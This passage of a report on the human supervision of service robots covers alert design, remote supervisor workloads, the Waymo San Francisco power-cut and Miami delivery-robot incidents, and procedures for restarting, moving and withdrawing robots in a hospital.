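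Studies usually report false alarms per run, which can make a monitor look more practical than it is. If each delivery takes ten minutes, the same fleet makes 1,200 deliveries a day. FoMo-FD's false-alarm rate of 2.5% would then produce about 30 false alarms a day, and FIPER's rate of 35% would produce more than 400. These figures are illustrative, since neither monitor was built for deliveries. A buyer should ask for the number of false alarms per robot-hour, measured in a building similar to its own.

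### Alarm fatigue

People who receive mostly false alarms come to expect the next one to be false, so they respond more slowly, turn down the sound or stop responding. This is called alarm fatigue, and hospital staff know it well from bedside monitors.

Alarm fatigue can cancel out the benefit of a more sensitive monitor. Suppose a sensitive monitor sends 22 alerts a day and the supervisor ignores 30% of them, while a stricter monitor sends five or six and the supervisor ignores 5% (invented figures). If the sensitive monitor detects 90% of events and the stricter one detects 70%, the supervisor responds to 63% of all events with the sensitive monitor and about 67% with the stricter one.

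The system can reduce needless alerts by waiting a few seconds before sending a non-urgent one, in case the problem clears. Römer and colleagues found that combining scores over a short period greatly reduced false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. The system can also group repeated alerts about the same problem, as long as a new problem still stands out. At Holland Park, the train driver mistook new alarms for the first one sounding again.

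Another approach is to alert a person only when that person can help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes an alert system trained to weigh how well the robot could manage alone against how much an intervention would achieve. In tests on exploration missions, robots made more progress per alert and operators had a lower workload than with a fixed threshold. A late alert on these missions slows progress but doesn't cause an injury, so the method suits stuck robots better than robots that may be hurting someone.

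On a ward, robot alerts add to the alarms that nurses already hear, so they should normally go to a porter or supervisor. A slow response to a robot alert is much less dangerous than a slow response to an alarm about a patient's heart, because the robot can stop while it waits for an answer.

### What an alert should contain

A useful alert names the robot and its location, describes what happened and what the robot is doing now, and asks a particular person to act by a particular time. It also states what happens if nobody answers. For the invented hospital, it could read:

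> Robot 7 has stopped outside Ward 3B on the third floor, with its brakes on. Its wheels met unusual resistance at 02:14. It is not blocking a fire door. Night porter, go to the robot and check whether anything is caught. Reply within 1 minute. If you don't reply, the alert goes to the charge nurse on 3B, and the robot stays stopped.

An alert reading "Anomaly score 0.87" would be much less helpful to a porter than one that identifies the problem, because the porter would not know how urgently to respond. If a learned monitor cannot identify the cause, the alert should include a note that the cause is unknown and a camera picture if one is available.

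The alert should go to someone who can solve the problem. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a method that assigns each robot failure to a person based on what the failure requires and each person's abilities, past success and workload. A remote operator, for example, can't pick up a cable from the floor. In the hospital, alerts about a snagged line should go to the porter, and alerts about a routing problem to the remote supervisor.

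Alerting one person at a time keeps people from assuming that somebody else will respond, but it takes longer if the first person is busy. If each person has a minute to respond, the third is alerted two minutes after the first. For a possible injury, the system should alert the porter and the ward at the same time and tell both who is going. Pressing "received" should stop the reminders for a few minutes but leave the alert open until someone confirms that the problem is over.

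### When the robot should stop before calling anyone

The robot should stop first if the harm could grow while it waits for an answer and stopping is unlikely to make things worse. For a wheeled supply robot, that suggests the following:

| Event | What the robot does at once | Who gets the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Contact or unexpected resistance | Stops | Porter, and the ward if a patient may be involved |
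| Fault in a scanner or other safety part | Stops | Porter |
| Lost position | Stops | Supervisor |
| Outside the permitted area | Stops | Supervisor |
| High score from a learned monitor, cause unknown | Slows down, and stops if the score stays high | Supervisor |
| No progress | Waits, or tries another route | Supervisor, after a set time |
| Low battery | Returns to its charger | Nobody, unless it can't get there |

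An alert that is usually false can still justify an automatic stop. Suppose one real event in twenty would injure someone if the robot carried on (an invented figure). If 8% of alerts are real, each alert carries a 0.4% chance of injury, double the 0.2% at which stopping became worthwhile in the authority example. A brief stop causes little disruption, whereas sending a porter to every alert takes up their time and attention. The robot can therefore stop at a lower threshold than the one for calling a person, and continue if the signal clears. After contact or unexpected resistance, though, it should wait for someone to check.

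Slowing the robot down gives the supervisor more time. In the 20 seconds a supervisor might take to respond, a robot covers 16 metres at 0.8 metres per second but 8 metres at 0.4. The operator has to choose the lower speed carefully, because some robots, including Omron's, switch off their protective fields when they move slowly.

Some events leave no time to call anyone. *SafeFall* (2025) detects that a humanoid is falling about 410 milliseconds before it hits the ground. The robot has to protect itself and the people nearby with a prepared movement, and an alert can only bring help afterwards.

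Any automatic response needs its own evidence that it is safe. In the blood-vessel robot study, the researchers linked a persistently high risk score to automatic withdrawal of the wire, but cautioned that they had not shown this to be safe or beneficial. They recommend that a person arm and supervise the system for now. Similarly, a robot on a ward that reverses away from an obstacle could pull a snagged line tighter.

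### Reports from staff and passers-by

People can notice things that no sensor measures, such as a frightened patient or a robot that is always in the way at mealtimes. To report a problem, they need a phone number and the robot's name or number. Both should appear on every side of the robot in letters large enough to read from a few metres away, for example "Robot 7. Problem? Call or text [phone number]." A QR code can be added, but some people will be unable to use it.

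The supervisor can use the robot's number to find it on the map, so a caller who doesn't know the building doesn't have to describe where it is. The person who answers should be able to pause the robot during the call. If a call centre can only take a message, the caller has to wait while someone else decides. If the robot is paused during a prank call, the call causes only a short pause, and the supervisor can check the camera before doing anything more disruptive.

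Phoning is too slow for an emergency. If a visitor takes 15 seconds to read and dial the number, 20 to get an answer and 15 to explain the problem (invented figures), a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second will have travelled 40 metres by then. The label should therefore tell people to press the red button if anyone is in danger, and to call about everything else.

A hospital should not expect many passers-by to report problems. Yu and colleagues placed a robot made to look like a stuck delivery robot in three public locations over nine days. It displayed a request for help behind a pair of lenses that people could look into. Most people walked past, paying it little attention, and a waving flagpole did not significantly increase involvement. People might respond more readily to a clear label or a real hazard, since the request was deliberately discreet and nobody was in danger. Still, a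 lack of calls is poor evidence that a robot is causing no problems.

Staff see the same robots every day and can report recurring faults, as long as reporting is quick and somebody tells them what happened. Their reports also help to measure what the monitor misses, since those problems don't appear as alerts in its log. If staff report ten real problems in a month and the monitor raised an alert for six of them, it is catching roughly 60% of the problems that staff notice. The share of all problems it catches may be lower, since both the monitor and the staff will miss some.

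## Supervising many robots from a distance

A remote supervisor may be busy with another robot when an alert arrives. If one person supervises twenty robots, waiting for that person's attention can take up most of the intervention time, and better sensors or brakes do not shorten this wait.

### From alert to outcome

Suppose Robot 7 has stopped outside Ward 3B because its wheels met unusual resistance. The supervisor has five things to do:

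1. Take the call, so that colleagues know somebody is dealing with it.
2. Rebuild the scene from the cameras and the log, including the seconds before the stop.
3. Decide whether the robot can continue, should move somewhere safer or needs a person on site.
4. Send the command, or phone that person.
5. Confirm the outcome. A message that the robot received the command does not prove that the corridor is clear.

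Distance causes the most trouble when the supervisor has to work out what happened around a stopped robot. The front camera may show an empty corridor while a drip line is caught on the robot's rear corner. The log might show motor effort rising for three seconds before the stop, which suggests a snag, but somebody on the ward still has to look.

Pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), a system for supervising drone fleets, give some idea of how long an intervention takes. Flying a drone by hand after a collision warning or a lost GPS signal took about 38 seconds, including 5 seconds to understand the situation, and replanning the drones' routes took about 51 seconds. A supervisor who had been watching another building would probably need longer.

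Network delay adds much less. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven US developers of self-driving vehicles, lists average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave a figure. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported 150 milliseconds for its remote staff in the United States and 250 for those overseas. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time, while a hospital robot at 0.8 metres per second travels 24 centimetres. The robot could still hit a patient's foot in that distance, so a supervisor steering it remotely should do so slowly.

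A prompt answer can also be wrong. US accident investigators found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator, although all seven companies told the senator's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. A supervisor therefore needs to be able to answer "I can't tell" and send someone to look.

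### How many robots one person can serve

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding robot swarms, credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich in 2003 and takes its definitions from later work by Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore the robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then spends attending to it. A robot that works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help gives a fan-out of 41.

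Researchers have found much lower values in practice. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out of 1.66 for a robot that could not plan its own actions and 2.30 for one that could. By the formula, people spent about 60% of their time on the first robot and 43% on the second. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found the benefit of adding simulated robots to a search task levelled off at about eight. Each drone in *FleetScape* needed an interaction about every 263 seconds, and half of these interactions were take-offs that needed only 5 seconds. With the times for the other interactions, these figures imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12.

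These figures depend heavily on the task, so a hospital can't simply adopt one. The neglect time also depends on where a robot stops. A robot in a storeroom may need nobody for an hour, but the same robot blocking a fire door needs someone at once.

The fan-out formula also leaves out waiting, because it assumes that robots never need help at the same time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn with occasional human help, estimates that ten robots would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It cautions that these averages put no limit on waiting times or simultaneous alerts.

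### How long a robot waits for an answer

A simple queue model gives an estimate of the wait. Suppose each robot calls about every 20 minutes and each call takes an average of 30 seconds (invented figures). With 20 robots, the supervisor receives one call a minute and is busy half the time. The average wait before the supervisor answers is:

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here, s is the average length of a call and ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy. With 20 robots, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is 30 seconds. With 36 robots, ρ is 0.9 and the average wait rises to 4.5 minutes. At 40 robots, just below the fan-out of 41, the formula gives no finite wait because calls arrive as fast as the supervisor can handle them.

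| Situation | One supervisor | Two supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| 36 robots calling at random: average wait | 4.5 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 20 robots all calling at once: wait for the last | 9.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

A second supervisor almost removes the ordinary wait but only halves the wait in a surge.

The single-supervisor model assumes that one person answers calls in the order they arrive, that most calls are short and a few are long, and that robots call at random and independently of one another. If every call took exactly 30 seconds, the average wait would be half as long. The model also assumes that calls arrive at the same rate however many robots are waiting. In a small fleet, the rate drops noticeably as more robots wait, because a waiting robot can't call again. Allowing for this reduces the average wait from 30 to about 23 seconds with 20 robots, and from 4.5 to about 1.5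 minutes with 36.

Some robots wait much longer than the average. With 20 robots, the simple model predicts that about 7% of calls go unanswered for more than two minutes, which is about four calls an hour. A fleet operator who promises an average response of 30 seconds could meet that average even if one robot blocked a resuscitation team for three minutes.

The assumption that robots call for help independently of one another is the most likely to fail in an emergency, because a power cut or a broken lift affects many of them at once.

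### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A total of 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait until someone answers.

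This worked for the first few hours. In a filing to California's public utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that requests rose far above their usual volume from about 5 p.m., and that some vehicles stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. During the eleven hours, its vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

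The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure is the number of stops, and some of the 829 vehicles must have stopped more than once. Waymo also says that some stops had other causes, such as congestion.

Emergency services had trouble reaching Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, counts 31 calls from dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totalling 2 hours 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when help would come.

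Reports to the city about driverless vehicles peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Some people may have reported problems late, but suspending a service does not remove vehicles already stopped in the road.

Accounts of the cause differ. Waymo blames a backlog of requests, while CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Both may have contributed. Extra remote staff can clear a backlog, but they can't help a vehicle they can't reach.

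Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that vehicles there ask for confirmation less often. Reducing requests should help more in a surge than adding a few agents. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

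A hospital can apply the same idea on a smaller scale. If a lift breaks down and seven robots are waiting for it, the system should send one alert about the lift, listing the seven robots, instead of seven separate calls.

The order in which a supervisor answers calls also matters. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean freeing particular vehicles first. A supervisor who answers calls strictly in the order they arrive might help a robot at the back of a queue while the one at the front still blocks the corridor.

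People on site also need a separate way to reach the remote supervisors. Waymo acknowledged that the surge had slowed its answers on the emergency hotline as well as its responses to vehicles. At least one person should be free to answer calls from staff and visitors, so that a nurse reporting a trapped patient does not have to wait behind requests for guidance from twenty robots.

### The robot on the railway track

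At about 8 p.m. on 15 January 2026, Guillermo Dapelo was walking his dogs in Miami when he saw a food delivery robot standing on a railway track. FOX 26 Houston's *Brightline train crushes delivery robot stuck on tracks in Miami* (2026) reports him as saying that the robot had been there for about 15 minutes and that an Uber Eats courier had phoned the company to tell it where the robot was. Minutes later, a passenger train destroyed the robot. There were no reports of injuries.

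The robot belonged to Coco Robotics, which told Fox Business' *SEE IT* that the robot had "experienced a rare hardware failure while crossing railroad tracks" and was not making a delivery. Coco added that its robots had crossed the same tracks several times a day for over a year, and that "human safety pilots" monitor them in real time. In its published comments, Coco does not say when a pilot noticed the problem, when the courier's call arrived or whether anyone contacted the railway. The failure may also have cut the robot's connection, leaving the pilot with only its last position.

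The reports conflict on where and when the collision happened. *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (Knese, 2026) places it in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday. Most other accounts place it in Miami on Thursday 15 January, as does a letter from Patronis (2026), a congressman who asked federal accident investigators what they planned to do about it. Knese was probably describing the same collision.

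The 15-minute figure is also less certain than the number of reports suggests. NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami* gives "at least 15 minutes", but that figure, like those in the other reports, appears to come from Dapelo. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026) draws on two press articles, so it is not independent confirmation.

If Dapelo was right, there was probably time to warn the railway. A train at speed may need more than a kilometre to stop, according to The Straits Times' *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train*. At 30 metres per second, braking steadily over one kilometre takes about 67 seconds. Suppose, using invented figures, that the pilot takes 1 minute to notice the problem, 2 to reach the railway's control room and 1 to explain, and the control room takes 1 more to warn the driver. The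 train would start braking 5 minutes after the robot stopped. An employee sent from 20 minutes away to fetch the robot would arrive too late.

The pilot should therefore phone the railway before trying to restart the robot or sending anyone to collect it. This requires the fleet operator to store the emergency number for every crossing on its routes. NDTV reports that when a Waymo car ended up on light rail tracks in Phoenix the same month, a transit agency employee saw it and the control centre heard about it immediately. A passing courier in Miami was less likely to know whom to call.

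### Someone on site has to be able to move it

The robot in Miami had already stopped and needed to be moved, so a stop button would not have helped. Nobody should step onto a railway to move a robot until the railway confirms that trains have stopped, but in most other places a person can safely push a small robot aside if its wheels turn. Some robots need battery power to release their brakes, so a hardware failure could lock the wheels when someone needs to move the robot. The fleet operator should provide a mechanical release or a trolley that can lift the robot.

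The person on site also needs permission to take control. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a stalled driverless car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If remote staff can't move the car, the company may release control to the firefighters. Each step takes the firefighters away from the emergency. The city documented at least four incidents during the power cut in which first responders moved the cars, while Waymo knew of two.

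Waymo and the city disagree about whose job it should be to move the company's cars. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complaining that responders are becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo replies that responders asked for the ability to move its cars and that it does not want them to do so by default. Responders need that ability because they may be the only people close enough, but the company should still employ enough people to recover its own vehicles.

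In the hypothetical hospital, a trained porter can move a stopped robot without the contractor's permission. If porters have to do this every day, the hospital should ask the contractor to fix the cause or pay for the porters' time.

### Commanding the whole fleet

Sometimes a supervisor has to command many robots at once, for instance when a fire alarm sounds. The fleet software should make clear whether a command pauses the robots or cancels their tasks. A robot whose task is cancelled may have no destination, so the supervisor should be able to send it to a parking place with the same command. A remote emergency stop is faster, but it leaves every robot where it is, and someone may have to reset each one in person.

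The screen should show what the robots have done as well as what the supervisor has ordered. If the supervisor orders twelve robots to stop and one is in a lift without a signal, the screen should read "11 stopped, Robot 4 not responding", so that somebody can go and look for it.

Bringing all the robots back at once can cause a new jam. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how, during the power cut, the company told its vehicles to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves. If a hospital has two lifts that each take one robot per two-minute trip (invented figures), twelve robots need 12 minutes to reach the basement. They should wait their turn in side rooms, because queuing at the lifts would block patients' beds.

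### When the network or the fleet server fails

If the network fails, a robot with a watchdog stops or follows a prepared response. Several vehicle companies told the senator's office that their cars often respond to a lost or slow connection by pulling over. The office objects that this assumes a car can pull over without help. A hospital robot faces the same problem if it loses its connection halfway through a lift door.

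The fleet server, the computer that assigns tasks and decides which robot uses the lift next, can fail even when the network still works. Depending on the product, the robots might then finish their tasks, stop where they are or wait at the lift for permission that never comes, so a buyer should find out which. If the supervisor's screen and commands run through the same server, the supervisor loses both, and the hospital has to rely on people in the corridors. They need a printed list of the robots' routes and parking places, because an electronic map may be unavailable too.

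When robots reconnect after an outage, they can cause another surge in demand for the operator's attention. If twelve reconnect together and each needs 30 seconds from one operator, the last waits 5.5 minutes. The system can avoid the surge by restarting the robots a few at a time, beginning with any that block a lift or an exit.

### What companies disclose about staffing

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although some vehicles would have been parked. Waymo repeated the figure of about 70 at a hearing in San Francisco on 2 March, according to CBS News, but SFCTA reports that the company declined at the same hearing to disclose the ratio of remote operators to its fleet. City officials may have wanted a more specific figure than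 the worldwide one.

The ratio alone can't show whether the staffing is adequate. If calls took 30 seconds, 70 agents could just keep up with 3,000 vehicles that each called every 21 minutes, but if calls took 2 minutes, each vehicle could call only every 86 minutes. Outsiders would need to know how often the vehicles call, and all seven companies refused to tell the senator's office. The office argues that frequent calls would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. The companies may also have commercial reasons for withholding the number, so their refusal doesn't prove that calls are frequent.

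Outsiders can check very little of what the companies do disclose. The figures come from the companies' own letters, blog posts and statements. Waymo files data on its vehicles' stops with the state regulator but claims the data are confidential, so San Francisco can't see how long each stop lasted or where it happened. Coco has stated that pilots monitor its robots in real time, without saying how many robots each pilot watches.

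A hospital is in a stronger position than a city because it can make disclosure a condition of the contract. It should ask for the number of robots per supervisor at the busiest hour, the number of calls per robot-hour, and the average and longest waits. It should also have access to logs showing when each call began and when someone answered. It should ask which other customers the same supervisors serve, because a regional power cut could make robots in several hospitals call at once.

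## Restarting, withdrawing and testing

After a robot stops, someone has to decide whether it goes back to work, often a porter who did not see what went wrong. The porter needs to carry out the steps in the right order, because the robot may set off as soon as they are finished.

### Restarting after an emergency stop

In the invented hospital, the porter could follow six steps:

1. Make the area safe, leaving the button pressed. Free anything caught on the robot and move people and trolleys out of its way.
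2. Find the cause. Walk all the way round the robot, read its screen and ask whoever pressed the button.
3. Clear the stored task, or confirm that the robot should still carry it out.
4. Release the button and reset the robot.
5. Start the robot from a place outside its path, with a view of the robot and the space it will enter.
6. Watch the first movements with a stop control within reach.

A stopped robot may have nothing wrong with it. The University of Hertfordshire says its research robot can go into an emergency stop merely because someone stepped too close while it was standing still. Omron's *HD-1500 Platform Safety and Unpacking Guide*, for an industrial robot, describes a screen that lists what triggered the stop, such as the front laser or the button on the panel. If someone pressed the button, the porter still has to ask why. If nobody knows and he finds nothing wrong, he can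 restart the robot once and follow it for longer than usual. Withdrawing a robot after every unexplained press would let one prankster put them all out of service.

The stored task has to be dealt with before the reset because the robot may still have its old destination. According to the University of Hertfordshire's *Initialisation and recovery*, a second Hertfordshire robot may head for that destination as soon as someone releases the emergency stop. That conflicts with ISO's two-step rule, and the person releasing the button may be standing in the way. The university advises anyone in doubt to restart the navigation software.

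Omron instead has the user reset the button, check that the surroundings are clear and then press ON. This order is reasonable on the HD-1500, whose motors stay off until someone presses ON, but it would be risky on the second Hertfordshire robot. Staff at a site with several models should clear the area before resetting the button on any of them. The HD-1500 scans its path before it moves off, but the scan might not detect a thin drip line caught on a rear corner, so someone still needs to walk round the robot.

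Some laboratory machines handle the stored task better. Agilent's *Emergency stops* describes one whose software makes the operator choose, after an emergency stop, whether to abort the task, retry it or skip to the next. Agilent's *Direct Drive Robot User Guide* describes another on which an emergency stop ends the run permanently. A supply robot could similarly let the porter choose whether it continues to the storeroom, returns to base or waits. If the manufacturer can't add that choice, cancelling the task after every emergency stop is a good default, since re-entering a destination takes only a minute.

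Someone should watch the robot's first movements closely because a mistake can develop quickly. In a dance workshop that Benford and colleagues recorded, a robot arm changed direction and came close to a dancer's thigh about two seconds later. The person in charge of the stop button already had her hand over it and pressed it in time. A porter who starts the robot and walks away can't do that, so he should stay beside it at least until it has passed the first turn or doorway.

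### Moving a robot that cannot drive itself

If the robot can't restart, someone may have to push it out of the way. This takes training, as Omron's guide to the HD-1500 shows. One person holds down the brake release button while at least one other pushes. They should push low and only from the corners, because pushing high on the load could topple the robot, and they shouldn't pull it, because there is no safe place to pull from. Omron prohibits using the HD-1500 near life-support systems, however, which rules out much of a hospital.

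Other robots need different handling. The MiR250 has pull handles under its covers, according to MiR's *Move the robot by hand*, but nobody should push it sideways. The brakes on both these robots need battery power to release, but *Further explanation*, a manual for another delivery robot, tells users to switch the power off before pushing. A porter who knows one model could therefore do the wrong thing with another, so each robot should carry its own instructions beside the brake release.

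A robot's weight also matters when it stops on a slope. Yujin Robot offers hospitals a delivery robot that weighs about 130 kg. On a 1-in-12 ramp, gravity pulls the unloaded robot downhill with about 106 newtons, roughly the weight of 11 kg. Omron forbids releasing the brakes on slopes steeper than 3% without precautions against rolling, and a 1-in-12 ramp is over 8%. A robot that stops on such a ramp should wait for trained people, who should unload it before moving it if they can do so safely.

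Moving a robot by hand can also make it lose track of its position. Releasing the MiR250's brakes cuts power to the motors and disconnects some of the sensors it uses for positioning. MiR's *Manual brake release* explains that newer software can work out the position from the scanners alone, while users of older versions have to set it themselves. After pushing any robot, porters should check that its position on the map is correct before restarting it.

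Each ward needs an agreed parking place that is level, clear of emergency routes and, if possible, near a charger, because a robot with a flat battery is much harder to move. On the HD-1500, staff have to charge a flat battery outside the robot, and lifting it takes at least three people. Once the robot is parked, a physical lock is more reliable than a sign. According to MiR, the MiR250 has a key whose "Locked" position blocks the wheels and prevents anyone from starting a task.

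In public places, the only people trained to move a robot may be far away. In June 2026, a DoorDash delivery robot drove into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona. Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026) reports that police had to contact the company, which sent a technician, and the robot left in a box truck. DoorDash said the robot had stopped and waited safely, but the police couldn't send it away themselves.

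### Resume, withdraw or suspend

The porter and his managers need criteria they can apply without an engineer:

| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Resume | Nobody was hurt, the robot is undamaged, and the porter has removed the cause or found nothing wrong after a single unexplained stop |
| Withdraw one robot | It injured someone or may be damaged, a safety part failed, or it keeps stopping without explanation |
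| Suspend the fleet, or part of it | Other robots may share the cause, or someone suffered a serious injury that nobody can yet explain |

Two crashes in Chicago in March 2026 show how the criteria would work. Robots from Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics drove through the glass of bus shelters within days of each other. The companies said nobody was injured, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters* describes videos in which the Serve robot stands still for a few moments, backs up and later drives away, shaking glass onto the pavement. The robot should have stayed in place until a crew arrived, because nobody yet knew the cause and the impact could have damaged its sensors. Coco's team collected its robot, and the company opened an internal investigation.

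It is harder to say whether Coco should have suspended other robots. Less than two weeks earlier, Coco had announced that it would begin using a new system that works out a robot's position from camera images. Neither company had explained its crash when Popular Science reported on the crashes, and it is unclear whether the Coco robot was using the new system. If it was, Coco should have returned the other robots to the old system until it understood the crash.

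Coco pointed out that this was its first such collision in more than a million miles, but most of those miles came before the new system. If its robots had driven 20,000 miles with the new system (an invented figure), the chance of a collision in that distance would be only about 2% at a rate of one per million miles. A collision that unlikely would justify suspending the update, though it wouldn't prove that the update caused it.

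The two robots might also have had trouble detecting the glass shelters. Omron warns that lasers can't reliably detect glass, although neither company had named this as a cause. If glass was a cause, the best response would be to keep both fleets away from glass shelters but let them use other routes.

A shared fault can also affect robots that each work properly. On a Monday morning later that year, several Coco robots blocked a Chicago pavement because a "deployment error" made them reroute at the same time as they left their station, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Withdrawing one robot would not have fixed the error, so the operator needs to be able to stop all departures from a station. A hospital with twelve robots can limit the damage from a bad software update by running the update on one robot for a week before installing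 it on the rest, and by keeping the old version ready.

#### Repeated minor stops

A hospital should withdraw a robot for minor stops when it has clearly more of them than the other robots. As an example with invented figures, suppose each of twelve healthy robots makes an average of two needless stops a week, at random. If the hospital inspects any robot with five or more stops in a week, at least one healthy robot will reach that limit about every other week. With a limit of seven, this happens about once in 19 weeks, so seven stops are much better evidence of a fault.

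Where robots stop matters as well as how often. If every robot stops at the same door, the hospital should change the route or the map. Omron gives similar advice to anyone who often has to move a robot by hand.

#### After an injury

After an injury, staff should free and treat the person, then leave the robot as it is unless it is in the way. The hospital should withdraw that robot even if the cause seems obvious, because the first explanation may be wrong. The other robots can continue only if there is good reason to think they don't share the fault.

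### Evidence before a return to service

A robot's return should require more evidence as the possible harm increases:

| What is returning | Evidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| A robot after a minor stop | An inspection and a watched restart | Trained porter |
| A withdrawn robot | The cause and its repair, a test of every stop button and scanner, and a supervised run past the place where it stopped | Fleet operator's technician and the charge nurse |
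| A suspended fleet | The same tests on one robot with the correction in place, then a return in stages | Fleet operator and hospital management, plus any public authority that ordered the suspension |
| A robot or fleet after a serious injury | All the relevant evidence above, plus a review by someone who neither makes nor runs the robots | The same people and the reviewer |

The contractor should not be the only one to sign for a withdrawn robot's return to service, because the contractor may lose money while the robot is idle. The charge nurse's signature confirms that someone has explained what happened and that the ward is ready to have the robot back. She doesn't have to judge the repair.

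If nobody finds the cause, the technician should record what they tried, and whether the robot returns to service should depend on how much harm a repeat could do. An unexplained stop in an empty corridor might justify a week of closer monitoring, while an unexplained collision with a patient should keep the robot out of service.

Repairs can introduce new faults. Omron requires users to repeat the risk assessment after any modification and confirm that all safety features work. It also requires them to test any user-added emergency stop before the robot enters service.

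### What to record

For every emergency stop, the hospital should record who stopped the robot, why, and who restarted it. The robot should log its sensor readings, position, stored task and network connection, and every command with its sender. The record should also include the software and map versions, because without them nobody can tell which other robots share the fault.

These records should make it possible to measure each part of the intervention time:

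| Part | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Video or sensor data for the start of the problem, and the person's account of when they saw it |
| Deciding | The person's account, or the time between a supervisor opening an alert and choosing a command |
| Reaching the control | Video, and the logged time of the press |
| Stopping | Wheel sensor data from the press to standstill, then the time when the robot no longer endangered anyone |

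Someone should ask the people involved before the shift ends, since estimates of intervals of a few seconds are rough even when memories are fresh. The clocks on the cameras and the robot must also agree. If the corridor camera's clock is 4 seconds ahead of the robot's, the error is nearly half of the 9 seconds in the drip line example.

A robot's log can accurately record what its software detected and still be misleading. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, describe a litter-collecting robot whose log listed 219 items from a 41-minute run. The evaluators counted 23, because they considered only the litter they had put out. The log also included litter already in the park and some rotten leaves that the software mislabelled as cigarette butts. Investigators should therefore keep the camera pictures as well as the robot's labels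 for them.

Logs have to survive a power cut because the last few seconds before a stop are usually the most useful. An emergency stop may leave the main computer running, but someone might then switch the robot off to push it, or a failing battery might have caused the stop. A power cut erases data held only in working memory, so a robot that saves its log every 30 seconds could lose its entire record of the drip line incident.

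The robot should save its log continuously to permanent storage, have enough backup power to finish writing, and protect the minutes around a stop from being overwritten. It should also send a copy elsewhere when the network allows. If there is no danger, staff should save the log before releasing the brakes, because releasing them disconnects some sensors on the MiR250. On the HD-1500, staff should then shut the robot down with the OFF button instead of the main power switch, because the controlled shutdown also saves the robot's position.

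### What the experts tested

Memmesheimer and colleagues evaluated three robots in Germany between 2023 and 2025. A humanoid called Pepper recommended books in a public library, while two other robots collected litter in a park and swept a station underpass. Experts in robotics, human-robot interaction, safety and economics agreed on the tests, which they ran first under controlled conditions and then in public.

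Everyone agreed to test whether each robot had an emergency stop button and whether it worked. Both cleaning robots stopped immediately when experts pressed the button. The study reports no result from this test for the library robot, which stayed attached to its charger throughout. The experts considered the risk of a collision minimal and concluded that complex safety tests were neither possible nor necessary. They had also discussed testing its electrical safety but decided this was not feasible during the event.

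In controlled tests, the litter robot's camera failed to detect a chrome pipe 1.1 centimetres thick, which represented the leg of a charcoal grill. A drip stand can be similarly thin and shiny, so a hospital should include one in its own tests. Under remote control, the same robot went faster than in autonomous mode and exceeded the acceptable impact force. A hospital should therefore test every mode, especially if supervisors steer robots after a stop.

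The experts ran no safety tests in the public phase, explaining that nobody had changed the robots. But the study also describes the robots as "continuously developed" and reports that the team did not systematically record software versions. Readers therefore can't check whether anything relevant to safety had changed.

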